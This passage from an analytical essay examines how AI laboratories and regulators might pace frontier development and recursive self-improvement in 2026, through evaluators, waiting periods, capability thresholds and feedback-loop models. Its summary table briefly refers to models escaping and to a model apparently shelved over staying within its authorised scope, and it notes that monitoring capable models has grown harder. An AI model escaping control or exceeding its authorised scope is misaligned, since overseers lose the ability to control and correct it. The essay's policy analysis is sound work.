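Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. The evaluators could make the measurement better and faster, because they would see problems as they arose instead of in a report months later. But their role is to verify, report and help assess. The three steps don't set a figure for a safe pace or give the evaluators the power to stop a training run.

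In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei said that evaluators had begun work, and he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block commercial releases and internal training or use if they judged the risks unacceptable. That would give regulators a binding power over the research loop that the September evaluators lacked.

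Anthropic also voluntarily moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Engineers call this kind of action feedforward, because it responds to an expected problem instead of an observed one. It avoids the delay in measurement, but its effectiveness depends on how accurately the problem was predicted.

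Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50. In his scenario of six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

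A fixed wait lengthens a short cycle proportionally more than a long one. It makes a half-year cycle only 8 per cent longer, but it would make a one-month cycle almost 50 per cent longer. The previous model can also continue to do research during the wait, which reduces the effect.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have become more capable. The proposal gives no figure for any threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την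 υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

| Measure | Target | Measurement | Binding action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | No model escapes | Incidents that staff notice | Training stops until OpenAI decides to resume |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model stays within its authorised scope | Internal tests | No public release |
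| Embedded evaluators | The company keeps its own commitments | Inspection from inside | None beyond reporting |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days before research use | Days since training | Voluntary |
| Amodei's principles for legislation | Speed limits | Risk assessments, tests and evaluators | Regulators could block training, if legislators agree |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | No figures yet | Perplexity and other evaluations | Nobody named to enforce them |

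In early December 2026, the measures companies had taken set no limit on the rate of progress, and the proposals that would limit it were not law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology companies signed in September, recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators but is voluntary.

### What the regulator should measure

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely pieces.

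According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a text into 100 pieces and another splits it into 200. If both give the whole text the same probability, the first could have a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. Regulators could correct for this, but perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A laboratory could therefore make its systems much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

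Ord proposes that leading laboratories report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training stage in which a program checks the model's answers. Dates are easier to check than a score for intelligence, and evaluators inside a laboratory could confirm when a training run began and when researchers started using the resulting model. If the reported generation times shrank, regulators would also know that they will have to react faster.

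However, generation times do not measure how much each generation improves. If every loop had to take at least 14 days, singular growth would be ruled out, but a laboratory could still in principle complete 26 generations a year. If each were 50 per cent more capable than the last, capability would grow about 38,000-fold over the year.

Ord also warns that measurements of AI capability are too rough to show what a loop close to a threshold will do. For example, METR's estimate for Anthropic had a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, so a regulator that had set a limit of twice the earlier pace could not have told whether Anthropic had broken it.

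### Slowing the pace or weakening the loop

Burtsev distinguishes measures that mainly change the pace of research, such as cutting funding, chips or staff, from measures that change the feedback itself, such as letting less of the AI's work reach the next system.

The table applies Burtsev's equation to a laboratory that starts with an R of 1.2, a half-year cycle and research costs that fall by 63 per cent a year. Each row changes one thing.

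| Change | R | What happens to a small lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | Doubles in 5.5 years |
| Half the research effort | 1.2 | Doubles in 9 years |
| Twice the cycle time | 1.2 | Doubles in 7.4 years |
| Operational closure falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.9 | Halves in 10 years |

Most of the steps companies took in 2026 belong in the second and third rows. Pauses and staff transfers reduce the effort going into capability research, and waiting periods lengthen the cycle. These steps give people time, which can be very valuable if people use it to make AI safer, but they don't move a loop from above the threshold to below it.

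One of Anthropic's changes could affect the last row. Mathur reports that the company now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. Operational closure falls if the company rejects some of them, but if it eventually approves them all, only the delay grows. Without measurements of closure, nobody can say how many rejections it would take to move R across the threshold.

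Regulators could also weaken the exchange between laboratories. If the two laboratories in the earlier example passed half as much to each other, their joint gain would fall from 1.1 to 0.9. Anthropic plans to move more research into secure computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, which would weaken this exchange somewhat.

But secrecy also deprives regulators of information, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment did. Embedded evaluators can partly solve this problem because they can see the details without publishing them, but they must also be able to alert someone with the power to act.

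### When rivals respond

Competition between laboratories can be a positive feedback loop. If one spends more on research, its rivals spend more to keep up, which pushes the first to spend more again. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader can set an example on safety.

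If competition works only like this, a slowdown should spread as well. Suppose two laboratories of equal size each change their research effort by 0.6 units for every unit the other changes. If one decides to cut 10 units, the other cuts 6, the first then cuts another 3.6, and so on, until their combined effort has fallen by 25 units.

People who object to one laboratory slowing down alone usually expect its rivals to speed up, because customers, investors and researchers would move to a laboratory that kept going. Suppose a second laboratory adds 0.6 units of effort for every unit the first one cuts, while the first still tries to keep up with any increase by the second. An original cut of 10 units then reduces their combined effort by only about 3. The loop has one minus sign, which makes it negative by Maruyama's rule, so competition would regulate the industry's pace by pushing it back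 up after a slowdown.

The events of 2026 give some support to each view. Altman said he agreed with Amodei about pacing, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI's proposal appeared within hours of Amodei's second essay. But these were statements, and a laboratory gives up much less by matching a statement than by matching a pause. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

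Some leaders also deny that a general slowdown is necessary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied this in September, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Mathur reports that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay across the American industry would cut the American lead by an eighth to a quarter. Amodei considers it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

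Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.
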